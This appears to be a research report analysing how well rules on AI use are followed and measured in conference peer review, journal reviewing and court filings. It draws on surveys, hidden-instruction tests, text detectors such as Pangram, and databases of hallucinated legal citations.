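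An author can conclude that the choice of rule made little difference to a paper's prospects. But the ban removed only part of AI use, so AI use could still affect scores. On the 940 shared papers, the confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from about −0.07 to +0.07. If the ban changed AI use in only 12.8% of reviews, as Pangram's results suggest, the effect on each of those reviews could be as large as 0.07 / 0.128, or about half a point in either direction, which is half the distance between "weak reject" and "weak accept". If the ban changed the behaviour of 69% of reviewers, as the survey responses suggest (91.5% minus 22.5%), the effect could be no more than about 0.1.

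This calculation is rough and assumes that the rule can affect scores only by changing AI use, but it shows that the result is more or less reassuring depending on which measure of compliance one believes. If LLMs make some reviewers more generous and others harsher, these effects can also cancel out in the average.

### How effective the ban looks on each measure

Dividing AI use under the ban by AI use under the permissive rule gives a simple measure of the ban's apparent effect. A ratio of 0 would mean the ban had ended AI use, and a ratio of 1 would mean it had changed nothing. The ratios below were calculated for this report from Kim and colleagues' figures.

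| Measure of AI use | Ban | Permissive rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: reviewers who reported any LLM use | 22.5% | 91.5% | 0.25 |
| Hidden instructions: reviews containing both phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.52 |
| Pangram: reviews of papers under each rule not classed as human-written | 47.8% | 63.0% | 0.76 |
| Pangram: the same, for randomly assigned reviewers | 51.8% | 64.6% | 0.80 |

Judged by the survey, the ban prevented three-quarters of AI use. Judged by Pangram on the randomly assigned reviewers, it prevented a fifth.

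Treating any of these ratios as the ban's effect requires two assumptions. One is that the reviewers under the two rules were otherwise alike, which holds only for the last row. The survey did not ask which rule people had preferred, so nobody can repeat its comparison for people without a preference. The choice of group matters because Pangram's ratio is 0.58 instead of 0.80 among people who got the rule they had asked for.

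The other assumption, that each instrument misses the same proportion of AI use under both rules, is almost certainly false. Reporting LLM use means admitting to a violation under the ban but not under the permissive rule, so reviewers under the ban have more reason to hide it. If only half of the LLM users under the ban reported their use, the true rate there would be 45% and the survey's ratio would be 0.49. The hidden instructions have a similar bias, because reviewers who are breaking a rule have more reason to look for the planted phrases and delete them.

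Pangram's figures, by contrast, probably understate how much AI use the ban prevented. Pangram misses most polishing and can't detect when a reviewer uses an LLM only to understand the paper. These are the two most common uses, and the permissive rule allowed both. If the ban mostly stopped these uses, Pangram's figures would miss much of its effect.

The true effect on all AI use therefore probably lies between the survey's ratio and Pangram's. For AI text in the reviews themselves, the randomised comparison is by far the best evidence, and it shows a modest effect.

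Logs would help to settle how candid reviewers are about their LLM use. In its *AI Reviewing Experiment*, NeurIPS is recording everything that volunteer reviewers type into an LLM it provides, along with the LLM's responses, and is also surveying the reviewers. Comparing the logs with the survey answers would show how well reviewers recall their own use when they have no reason to hide it, but not what they hide when they have a reason to.

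### The chance of being caught

The survey and the hidden instructions together give a rough estimate of how likely a reviewer who broke the ban was to be caught. This calculation, too, is this reference's own. ICML had about 10,900 main-track reviewers under the ban. The test caught 506 of them, which leaves about 10,400. If 22.5% of those had used an LLM, about 2,340 people broke the ban and escaped:

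506 / (506 + 2,340) ≈ 18%

The organisers caught roughly one in six of the reviewers who broke the ban. This estimate assumes that survey respondents were typical of the reviewers who were not caught, and that they answered truthfully. The Pangram results suggest that at least one of these assumptions is false. If 48% of all reviewers under the ban used an LLM, about 5,200 people did, and the organisers caught only one in ten of them.

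The chance of detecting any single review was even lower. If 47.8% of the 53,000 reviews under the ban contained AI text, then about 25,000 did, and the test flagged 795 of them, or about 3%.

These averages combine very different risks of being caught. The test was almost certain to catch a reviewer who uploaded the PDF for each of five papers and pasted in the answers unread, but it could not catch one who only had an LLM polish their own draft.

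Deterrence depends on the risk people think they face, which the survey did not measure. With a paper at stake, many reviewers might be deterred if they believed the risk was one in six. But if they assumed that nobody could detect AI use, the actual odds made no difference until ICML announced the rejections.

### Why reviewers broke the rule, and why others kept it

In the survey, 527 LLM users said in their own words whether any of their use, "during this or other review cycles", might have been inappropriate. Kim and colleagues found that those who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use commonly cited too many papers to review, too little time, and uncertainty about where acceptable help ended. They do not report how many people gave each explanation. The answers cover people under both rules and also earlier conferences, so they don't establish why the 165 people who admitted to breaking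 the ban did so.

Reviewers who break the permissive rule can plead uncertainty more plausibly than those who break the ban. They might honestly wonder whether having an LLM check a proof counts as delegating their judgement. The ban is harder to misunderstand because it "strictly" prohibits LLMs at every stage of reviewing, though reviewers could perhaps be unsure about AI features built into ordinary writing software.

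Workload is a more convincing reason to break either rule. Of the reviewers who used LLMs, 76.3% said doing so saved them time. In the earlier survey by Agarwal and colleagues, about 40% said they would be hampered without an LLM to help with writing, and might stop reviewing.

It is still odd that people who needed an LLM accepted a ban when they could have asked for the permissive rule. Part of the reason may be that authors who required the ban for their own paper also had to accept it as reviewers. In the same survey, about half of respondents said they would require the ban for their papers, but only about 40% strongly preferred it for their own reviewing. Some reviewers may have accepted the ban mainly to keep LLMs out of the reviews of their own papers.

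A few answers describe what the rules were meant to prevent. One reviewer had sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and another no longer felt full ownership of the review. A detector would not necessarily have found evidence of either.

Of the 649 reviewers who had not used an LLM, 567 were under the ban. Among the 609 who explained why, 61.7% cited the rule. Many of them gave other reasons as well. About 22% wanted to keep their judgement independent, about the same share did not trust LLMs, and 12.2% saw no need for one. So the rule still seems to have restrained a good number of people simply because it was the rule, even though enforcement was weak. It is unknown how many of them would have used an LLM without it, since people who dislike LLMs can also cite the rule as the easiest explanation.

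Area chairs are a partial comparison group, because ICML gave them no specific guidance on LLMs. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 (46.9%) had used an LLM in their work as area chairs, and this use does not count as a breach. Among those who had not used one and explained why, 30.5% gave policy-related reasons, such as not knowing whether it was allowed.

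## Other conferences and journals: estimating AI text across whole sets of reviews

ICML could hide instructions in its papers, assign rules at random and survey its reviewers. Investigators elsewhere have usually had only the finished reviews, so they have had to infer AI use from the wording. They can run a text detector on each review and count how many it flags, or they can use a mixture estimate, which finds the proportion of AI text that best fits the words in the whole set without classifying individual reviews.

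### Judging each review or only the total

The simplest detectors use an LLM to calculate how probable each word of a text is, given the words before it. LLMs favour probable words, so a text that is predictable throughout probably came from one. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero instead use neural networks trained on examples. Pangram's developers match each human text with a very similar LLM-written one, which should keep the network from classifying texts by topic. Both products label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human".

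The mixture estimate comes from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024). Certain adjectives suddenly became more common in reviews for ICLR 2024, and "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to occur in a sentence as before. A single use of the word doesn't show whether an LLM wrote the review, but thousands of reviews together show how far the vocabulary has shifted towards that of an LLM.

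Liang and colleagues took reviews from before ChatGPT and had an LLM review papers under the same instructions. For each adjective, they calculated how often it occurs in human text and how often in AI text. Multiplying these probabilities over all the adjectives, present and absent, gives the probability of a text x if a human wrote it, P(x), and if an LLM did, Q(x). If a fraction α of the texts came from an LLM, the probability of finding x in the set is

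(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

The best estimate of α is the value that makes the whole set most probable. In practice, analysts add up logarithms and look for the highest total, called the log-likelihood:

L(α) = sum over all texts of log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

Suppose only two adjectives matter. "Meticulous" occurs in 2% of human reviews and 40% of AI reviews, while "confusing" occurs in 30% of human reviews and 10% of AI reviews. An analyst with 1,000 reviews of unknown origin sorts them by which of these adjectives they contain.

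| Adjectives in the review | Probability if human | Probability if AI | Reviews found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6% | 4% | 13 |
| Only "meticulous" | 1.4% | 36% | 83 |
| Only "confusing" | 29.4% | 6% | 247 |
| Neither | 68.6% | 54% | 657 |

The log-likelihood is −896.3 if 10% of the reviews are AI-written, −884.4 if 20% are, and −891.8 if 30% are, so the best fit is about 20%. But the analyst can't tell which reviews make up that 20%. A review that contains "meticulous" but not the other word has an 87% chance of being AI-written, and one with neither word has a 16% chance. A mixture estimate can therefore support a policy, but it can't justify accusing a particular reviewer.

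Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews in known proportions, and its error stayed below 2.4 percentage points. At four conferences held after ChatGPT's release, they estimated the share of sentences that were AI-written or substantially AI-modified at 6.5% for CoRL 2023 (a robotics conference), 9.1% for NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023 (a conference on language processing). For reviews written before ChatGPT, the method gave between 1.6% and 2.4% at the three conferences with earlier data, so about two points of each figure may be error. Fifteen journals of the Nature group showed no significant rise.

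These figures estimate the share of sentences written by AI, not the share of reviews, and they include AI use whether or not the conference allowed it. The figure of 10.6% could mean that a tenth of reviewers had an LLM write everything, or that a fifth had it write half. Liang and colleagues thought the second kind of use was more likely. In their tests, the method counted a review as AI text when an LLM had expanded it from an outline, but having an LLM correct typos and grammar barely changed the estimate.

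The method also assumes that human and LLM vocabularies stay the same. If reviewers pick up "meticulous" from reading LLM output, the estimate rises even if none of them used an LLM. If a new LLM stops using the word, the estimate falls. Analysts therefore have to keep updating the AI sample, but they can't update the human sample in the same way because only older text is certain to be free of AI.

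*AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the method to a much larger collection of over two million biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, the estimated share of AI sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking countries. Later work on peer review has mostly returned to classifying each document. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) lists a finding that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews had AI assistance, which is compatible with an estimate of 10.6% of sentences. It also lists estimates for 2025 of about 20% of reviews at ICLR and 12% at *Nature Communications*, one of the journals where Liang and colleagues had found no rise.

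### What detectors make of polished reviews

Classifying each review tells an organiser which ones to look at, but the labels are only useful if they match what the rule forbids. Saha and colleagues tested whether they do, using 50,156 reviews with graded levels of AI help. They started from 3,499 reviews written in 2017 or earlier. LLMs then wrote complete reviews of the same papers, expanded key points taken from the human reviews, or polished the human reviews for grammar, flow and clarity. Nihar Shah, a co-author of the study, also helped invent the hidden-instruction test, a rival to text detectors.

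The table shows how often the two commercial detectors labelled a review "AI". The rows on AI help come from the harder part of the data, which used newer LLMs and more varied prompts.

| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| LLM wrote it all | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| LLM expanded a human's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Human wrote it, LLM polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Human wrote it unaided | 0% | 1.0% |

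The three free detectors did worse. The best of them, Fast-DetectGPT, caught only about 70% of the fully AI-written reviews.

Even a 3% false positive rate can produce many false accusations under a limited-use rule, because such a rule encourages reviewers to polish their text with an LLM. NeurIPS 2025 reviewers wrote over 75,000 reviews. If they had all used an LLM only to polish their text, a detector with this error rate would have wrongly flagged about 2,250 reviews. The number would be higher if reviews labelled "Mixed" also counted as violations. The risk also depends on which LLM the reviewer used. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model.

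If reviewers ask an LLM to polish a review but attach the paper or forget to tell the LLM to preserve the content, it often adds criticisms of its own. Pangram labelled as "AI" around 20% of reviews polished this way. Some of these reviewers would have broken the rule without knowing it.

Even a more accurate detector could not establish whether a reviewer has broken a limited-use rule, because that depends on who formed the judgement and a detector analyses only the wording. If a reviewer reads the paper, notes five weaknesses and has an LLM write them up, the detector labels the review "AI" nine times out of ten. A review would probably be labelled human if the reviewer asked an LLM for the weaknesses and wrote them up without its help, although that is the worse breach of a rule meant to protect judgement.

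A total ban avoids this problem because the organiser does not have to tell permitted AI text from forbidden AI text, and can count "Mixed" as a breach too. This makes a large difference against "humanizers", programs that paraphrase AI text to disguise it. When Saha and colleagues ran fully AI-written reviews through one, Pangram labelled 44.6% of them "AI" and another 48.2% "Mixed", so counting both labels as breaches would catch 92.8%.

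Polishing is the main kind of AI use that a ban fails to catch, because Pangram labels about three-quarters of polished reviews as human. GPTZero labels only 10.5% of them as human, but it also labels 1% of unaided reviews as "AI". If all 53,000 reviews under ICML's ban had been compliant, that rate would have meant about 530 false accusations.

Even a total ban usually has an exemption that makes it harder to tell who complied. Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion Grammarly made on 100 human reviews, and Pangram labelled 11 of them "Mixed". ICML's ban exempted grammar checkers, so some of the reviews that Pangram flagged there may have complied. But the exemption can hardly explain a flagged share near one half. Even if every reviewer had accepted all of Grammarly's suggestions, that would account for only about 11% of reviews.

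### Testing the claim that AI wrote 21% of ICLR's reviews

In November 2025, Pangram's developers ran their detector on the public reviews of ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 were fully AI-generated and that over half showed some AI involvement. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) puts the total at 75,800 reviews, which is consistent with the 21% in Emi's title.

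The figure is not a breach rate, because ICLR required reviewers to disclose AI use and did not ban it. The breach rate would be the share of reviews with undisclosed AI use or false claims. Saha and colleagues group ICLR's rule with those that permit only polishing, but the organisers' statement focuses on disclosure and honesty. Emi did not compare the labels with reviewers' disclosures, and says the analysis was not meant to call out individuals, since ICLR allowed LLMs. However, Emi argues that a fully AI-generated review probably violates ICLR's code of ethics, because the reviewer presents an LLM's opinion as their own.

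Emi's check on false positives used ICLR reviews from 2022. The detector labeled about one in 1,000 of them lightly edited by AI and none fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that few reviews written without AI ended up in the 21%. The check doesn't test how the detector labels reviews that people wrote and then improved with an LLM, because hardly any existed in 2022.

Saha and colleagues' error rates allow a rough correction. If all the reviews that weren't fully AI-generated had been polished, 3.1% of them would have been wrongly labeled as fully AI-generated. The true share of fully AI-generated reviews would then be (21% − 3.1%) / (98.3% − 3.1%), or about 19%, so mislabeled polished reviews alone would lower the 21% estimate only slightly.

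Reviews that began as the reviewer's own notes affect the estimate far more. If a tenth of ICLR's reviews had begun this way, they would have supplied about nine of the 21 percentage points. Saha and colleagues tested a version of Pangram closely related, but not identical, to the one Emi used, so the exact numbers may differ. Still, the evidence supports the claim that AI wrote the text of about a fifth of the reviews, but not that it did the reviewing for a fifth of the papers.

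Emi argues that AI often made the judgement itself, because reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores, and a tool that only rephrased people's opinions should not have changed the scores. But lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI. At ICML, where the organisers assigned the rules at random, average scores hardly differed between the rules, although the ban removed only part of the AI use.

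ICLR's organisers used the detectors' labels to decide which reviews deserved a closer look, not as proof. They relied on senior committee members to find concrete evidence, such as invented references or false statements about the paper. This protects reviewers who used an LLM only to polish their text, but someone who submitted a competent review written entirely by an LLM, without disclosing it, would probably go unpunished.

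### Why whole papers are easier to judge

NeurIPS went further with position papers. NeurIPS (2026) reported rejecting 178 of the 969 submissions to that year's track (18.4%) for excessive AI use, and asking for evidence that another 123 (12.7%) had complied with its rule. The rule required people to write the paper substantially themselves, using AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text", and to declare any AI use.

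Pangram splits a long document into windows and classifies each one separately. A paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags. With the usual windows of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of submissions scored 100%. One AI-written paragraph might get a whole window flagged, so the organisers switched to windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They rejected papers that scored at least 90%, or at least 80% if there were other grounds for suspicion, such as several solo papers by the same author. They also rejected 22 papers that scored at least 50% and whose authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.

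A paper is less likely than a review to be falsely flagged because it has more windows. The reviews that Saha and colleagues tested averaged about 350 words, and most fitted into a single window. In *An analysis of AI-generated content*, which applied NeurIPS's scoring to a workshop's papers and reviews, each written field of a review was usually just one or two chunks. One mistake can therefore get a review flagged. In a polished paper of 30 windows, each with a 3% chance of a false flag, the chance that 15 or more are falsely flagged is less than one in 100 trillion if the errors are independent.

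Saha and colleagues point out that the errors may not be independent. If an author's natural style resembles an LLM's, the detector could make the same mistake in every window, however long the paper is. In the worst case, 3% of polished papers would score 100%. If all 969 papers were polished, that would be 29 papers, which is serious for their authors but a small part of the 178.

NeurIPS's own checks only partly settle this. None of 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT's release, scored 50% or more, which suggests that false flags are rare for unaided writing. To test permitted editing, the organisers had an LLM revise passages from only ten papers, and Pangram flagged none. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 25% of such passages, it would flag none in a sample of ten about one time in 18.

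The rejections are also easier to defend because the rule limited who could write the text, which is what a detector examines. An author who thought of every argument but had an LLM write all the text would still have broken the rule. Under most reviewing rules, the same flag would not show whether the reviewer had delegated the judgement or only the writing.

The 18.4% is therefore close to a real breach rate per paper, and is probably an underestimate. In a test on ten position papers written entirely by ChatGPT, only seven scored 90% or more with the smaller windows. Authors could clear any of the 123 papers under suspicion by supplying a version history showing the paper before and after the AI edits. Those who had kept no drafts would have had trouble doing so, whether or not they had complied.

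### A ban at ten cancer journals

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) offers a rare comparison of the same journals before and after a total ban on AI in reviewing. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector over 29,544 reviewers' comments submitted to the AACR's ten journals from 2021 to 2024. The detector was Pangram's, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), which quotes a report in *Nature*.

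Detections rose through 2023, then fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter, after the journals had introduced the ban. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but their two counts give a drop of 26%. Even that may be due to chance, which often produces differences nearly as large between counts this small. But AI use was rising everywhere, so detections might have exceeded 46 that quarter without the ban. There was no comparison group to test this.

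The upward trend then resumed. In 2024, when the ban was in force all year, the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments (4.8%), an average of 87 per quarter and nearly twice the number just before the ban.

Unlike the ICLR figure, this 4.8% is a breach rate, because the journals banned all AI use. The detector could not tell AI editing or translation from complete generation, but all three broke the ban. False positives hardly affect the result. The detector flagged four of 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT's release, so about two of the 348 flags would be wrong. The 4.8% is a minimum, though, because the detector could easily have missed reviewers who had an LLM polish their own words.

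It is also about a tenth of the share that Pangram flagged under ICML's ban two years later. Cancer researchers may use LLMs less than machine-learning researchers, LLM use grew quickly in those two years, and the newer version of Pangram may detect lighter editing, so the difference does not show that journals enforce bans better than conferences.

The cancer journals instead required authors to disclose AI use. According to the *Nature* report, the detector flagged 23% of abstracts in 2024, and fewer than 25% of authors disclosed AI use. If the second figure covers only authors whose abstracts were flagged, at least 17% of all abstracts contained undisclosed AI text. If it covers all authors, almost as many could have disclosed AI use as were flagged, and the breach rate might be far lower.

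### Surveys that did not ask about the rule

Frontiers, a large publisher of open-access journals, surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and found that 53% of reviewers used AI tools, according to its announcement, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025). This is the best-known figure on AI in journal reviewing. The news digest Briefly reported it in *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*, and the headline added "often against guidance".

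The survey can't establish how often reviewers break bans on AI use. According to the full white paper, *Unlocking AI's Untapped Potential* (2025), Frontiers asked "How often do you use AI tools when peer reviewing articles?" but did not ask which journal the review was for or what that journal allowed. Researchers commonly review for several publishers, so the same person may be banned from using AI for one review and allowed to use it for the next.

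Rules on reviewers' use of AI differ a great deal. Frontiers says in its *Reviewer guidelines* that it may permit AI tools if the reviewer keeps the manuscript confidential. Its *AIRA Review Guide* forbids reviewers to upload manuscripts to outside tools but offers them Frontiers' own AI assistant. The journals of the American Association for Thoracic Surgery prohibit reviewers from using generative AI to evaluate manuscripts (*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Peer Review Process*). The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors leaves the choice to each journal and asks reviewers to disclose AI use (*Use of AI by Reviewers*). Some of the 53% were surely under a ban, but nobody knows how many. Some reviewers didn't know the rules themselves. One early-career researcher quoted in Frontiers' *AI in peer review* (2025) said, "I don't know what journals allow."

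The breakdown by task is of limited help because the most common use, report writing (59%), is described by Frontiers as "drafting or polishing", and many limited-use rules forbid one and allow the other. Summarising the findings came second, at 29%. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) wrongly reports that only 24% had used AI for reviewing in 2024. In the white paper, 24% is the share of reviewers who had increased their use over the past year, so it doesn't measure how many used AI before.

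*AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), a smaller survey by the physical sciences publisher IOP Publishing, separated the tasks more clearly. Of 348 researchers, 113 (32%) said they had used AI tools to support their reviewing at least once. The most common use, reported by 73 people, was to improve the flow and grammar of a finished review. Another 46 had used AI to digest or summarise the article.

IOP Publishing now allows reviewers to use AI to edit the language of a completed review or translate it, which they should disclose. It forbids them to have AI summarise the manuscript or write any part of the report. Between 13% and 21% of respondents had at some time done something this rule forbids, depending on how much the groups overlap and excluding 24 "other" answers. This range is not a breach rate, because the reviews may have been for other publishers or written before the rule. But IOP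 Publishing notes that most publishers forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to consumer AI tools or have these tools evaluate them, so many of these uses probably did break a rule.

Only six people said they had given an AI tool a full article and asked it to write the review, while 15 said they had used one to expand a simple review or a list of points. These numbers are small, and people may find the second use easier to admit. But if ICLR's reviewers used AI in similar proportions, most of the reviews that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated would have started from the reviewer's own points.

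## Court filings: false citations and undisclosed AI drafting

Outsiders can read much of what people file in court, so they can look for AI use without the court's help. Filings also cite earlier cases, and anyone with a legal database can check whether those cases exist. Establishing whether a rule forbade the AI use is harder, because most courts allow it and the rules in the rest differ, sometimes from one judge to the next.

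### Few bans, many duties to disclose or check

In June 2026, Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a law firm's tracker of American courts, had five entries that prohibit AI use, 145 that require disclosure or verification, and 357 that suggest caution. An entry may be one judge's standing order or a rule for a whole district, so these numbers don't give the share of courts with each kind of rule.

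*How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found that 167 of the 249 (67%) had no policy on AI, 19 (8%) required parties to disclose AI use, and six (2%) banned some uses. The six prohibit, for example, using AI to generate witness statements or putting confidential information into an AI tool, but none bans AI for legal research.

American bans can go much further. Judge Newman of the federal court for the Southern District of Ohio forbids any use of AI to prepare a filing and threatens sanctions up to dismissal of the lawsuit. The order exempts information from search engines and Microsoft's office software, according to Michelle Yeary, who surveyed such orders for the Drug and Device Law blog. Microsoft now includes an LLM assistant, Copilot, in that software, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption covers much of what the order bans.

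The Northern District of Texas instead requires disclosure. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a brief, a document setting out a party's legal arguments, must disclose this on the first page under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence". The judge may also order them to identify the parts they prepared with it. New York's state court system discourages such requirements, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*.

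Verification rules address accuracy rather than who wrote the text. Judge Olvera of the Southern District of Texas lets parties certify either that they will not draft with generative AI or that a person will check whatever it drafts. Ontario requires every written argument to include a certificate that the cited authorities are authentic, whether or not the party used AI.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) states, without citing a source, that most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI. Most of the orders Yeary found came from individual judges. Anyone measuring breaches therefore has to look up the rule for each judge, and sometimes for each type of document.

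### What a false citation shows

An LLM writes a citation the way it writes any other text, by producing what is likely to come next, so it can give a plausible case name, volume and page number for a case that doesn't exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

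Other false citations are partly right. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that volume and page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The paper also counts wrong page references, altered quotations, and real cases cited for points they do not support.

A citation to a case that does not exist is the clearest sign of AI use. Invented cases were rare before LLMs, though Liu and colleagues mention one from 2009. Wrong page numbers and misquotations are much weaker evidence, because people also make these mistakes without AI. Liu and colleagues found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers filed before LLMs were available.

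False citations reveal only careless use, because someone who has an LLM write a whole brief can look up every case and remove the false ones before filing.

A false citation also does not always reveal a breach of a rule on AI. Under a disclosure rule, it reveals a breach only if the filer disclosed no AI use. Under a verification rule, the false citation is itself the breach, even if a person made it up. Where a court has no rule on AI, the filer has broken only the general duties that apply to every filing.

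A filer who submits a false citation under a ban may have used a tool that the ban permits. The Western District of North Carolina requires a certificate that nobody used AI for the research, but exempts AI built into traditional legal research tools. Some of these tools hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. A lawyer who relied on one could file a false citation without breaking the ban, though they would have broken the court's requirement to check every citation.

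### Who appears in the databases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the best-known database of these cases in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026, using referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to obtain.

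Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, though it also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. False citations that nobody notices, or that a judge ignores or deals with orally, will usually not appear. Charlotin says he does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in filings.

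Hicks reports that most cases in the database involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, which is more than a third of the total. Lawyers make up a smaller share of a British collection. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classed 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving self-represented parties and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. The rest were mixed or unclear.

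Lee warns that these figures do not establish which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group made in the same courts. Self-represented parties appeared in only 16.8% of the federal civil cases that Shah and Levy counted for fiscal year 2025. This low share does not establish that they file false citations far more often than lawyers, because Charlotin's database also covers state courts, where far more people represent themselves, and dozens of other countries. Judges may also be more inclined to write about a lawyer's false citation than about one by a layperson who didn't know that chatbots invent cases.

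### Why a count of cases is not a breach rate

An invented example shows how much happens between AI use and a database entry. Suppose people make 100,000 filings in a year.

| Stage | Share of the previous stage | Filings |
|---|---|---|
| All filings | | 100,000 |
| Drafted with AI | 20% | 20,000 |
| Contain a false citation | 2% | 400 |
| Somebody notices and the court says so | 50% | 200 |
| A researcher records the decision | 50% | 100 |

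If the court banned AI use entirely, 20% of filings would breach the rule, while the database's 100 entries would cover 0.1% of filings. If the court only required people to check their citations, at least 0.4% of filings would breach the rule, and the 100 entries would represent up to a quarter of those breaches.

Suppose the database gains 200 entries the next year. AI drafting may have doubled to 40%, or false citations may have doubled to 4% of AI-drafted filings. Or people may have behaved as before, but judges noticed every false citation instead of half, or the researcher recorded every decision. Alternatively, the number of filings may have doubled, which would double the number of breaches but not change the breach rate.

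Several of these stages have changed. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that federal civil cases filed by self-represented plaintiffs rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter before ChatGPT's release to 6,423 after it. False citations have also become easier to notice. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers software that checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in its collection.

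Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked over 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, which raises the chance further unless the filer checks the citations.

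The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. This is plausible, but recent decisions may take time to reach the database, and some errors may have become harder to spot. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models made errors that checking whether a case exists would not catch, such as relying on real decisions that courts had since set aside or conceding points that the client could have won.

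A falling count is therefore quite compatible with growing AI use.

### AI text in complaints

Two studies have looked for AI text in complaints filed in American federal courts. A complaint is the document that starts a civil lawsuit. Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram put the probability that AI had generated its text above zero.

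| Year of complaint | Complaints | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 800 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 200 | 21 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 36 | 18.0% |

With only 200 complaints, the 95% confidence interval for 2026 is about 13% to 24%, but the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy contained no legal text. However, Pangram flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, which are legal text, and this largely answers the objection. Even if the false positive rate were 0.7%, about the highest rate consistent with this result, correcting for it would lower the 18% only to about 17%.

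The response also notes that detectors are more likely to flag text by people whose first language is not English. This objection is stronger for self-represented people, but the response wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as theirs. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and probably over-represents them, because it comes from an archive that depends on users of a browser extension, who are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and legal researchers. This mix also makes the older complaints a weaker test of how often Pangram wrongly flags self-represented people. A third objection is that paraphrasing can defeat detectors, which would make the 18% too low.

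Cohen-Sasson studied 12,842 complaints from fiscal years 2018 to 2025, all by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights or "other statutory" cases. Cohen-Sasson combined three signs of AI writing into a score rather than using a commercial detector. The signs were more uniform sentence length, more words that LLMs favour, and a more varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints with a high score, then subtracted the share flagged in the period before ChatGPT, since some people already wrote this way.

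The net increase was 13.9 percentage points for freely written complaints and 4.3 points for those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI text. For the freely written complaints, a looser cutoff gives 15.4 points and a stricter one gives 10.3.

Subtracting the baseline corrects for false positives but not for missed AI text. If the three signs flagged 5% of human-written complaints and 60% of AI-drafted ones, a net increase of 13.9 points would mean that AI had drafted about 25% of complaints (13.9 / (60 − 5)). Nobody knows what share of AI-drafted complaints the signs catch, so the 13.9% is best read as a minimum, provided that people's own writing has not changed.

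That condition may not hold, because the plaintiffs have changed. In the later period, 79.4% of flagged complaints came from people with no earlier case in the sample, compared with 70.2% of unflagged ones. If better-educated people have begun to sue without lawyers, their complaints might look more like AI text for that reason alone. But the three signs occur together in the same complaint much more often than before, which a common source such as an LLM would explain better than a change in plaintiffs.

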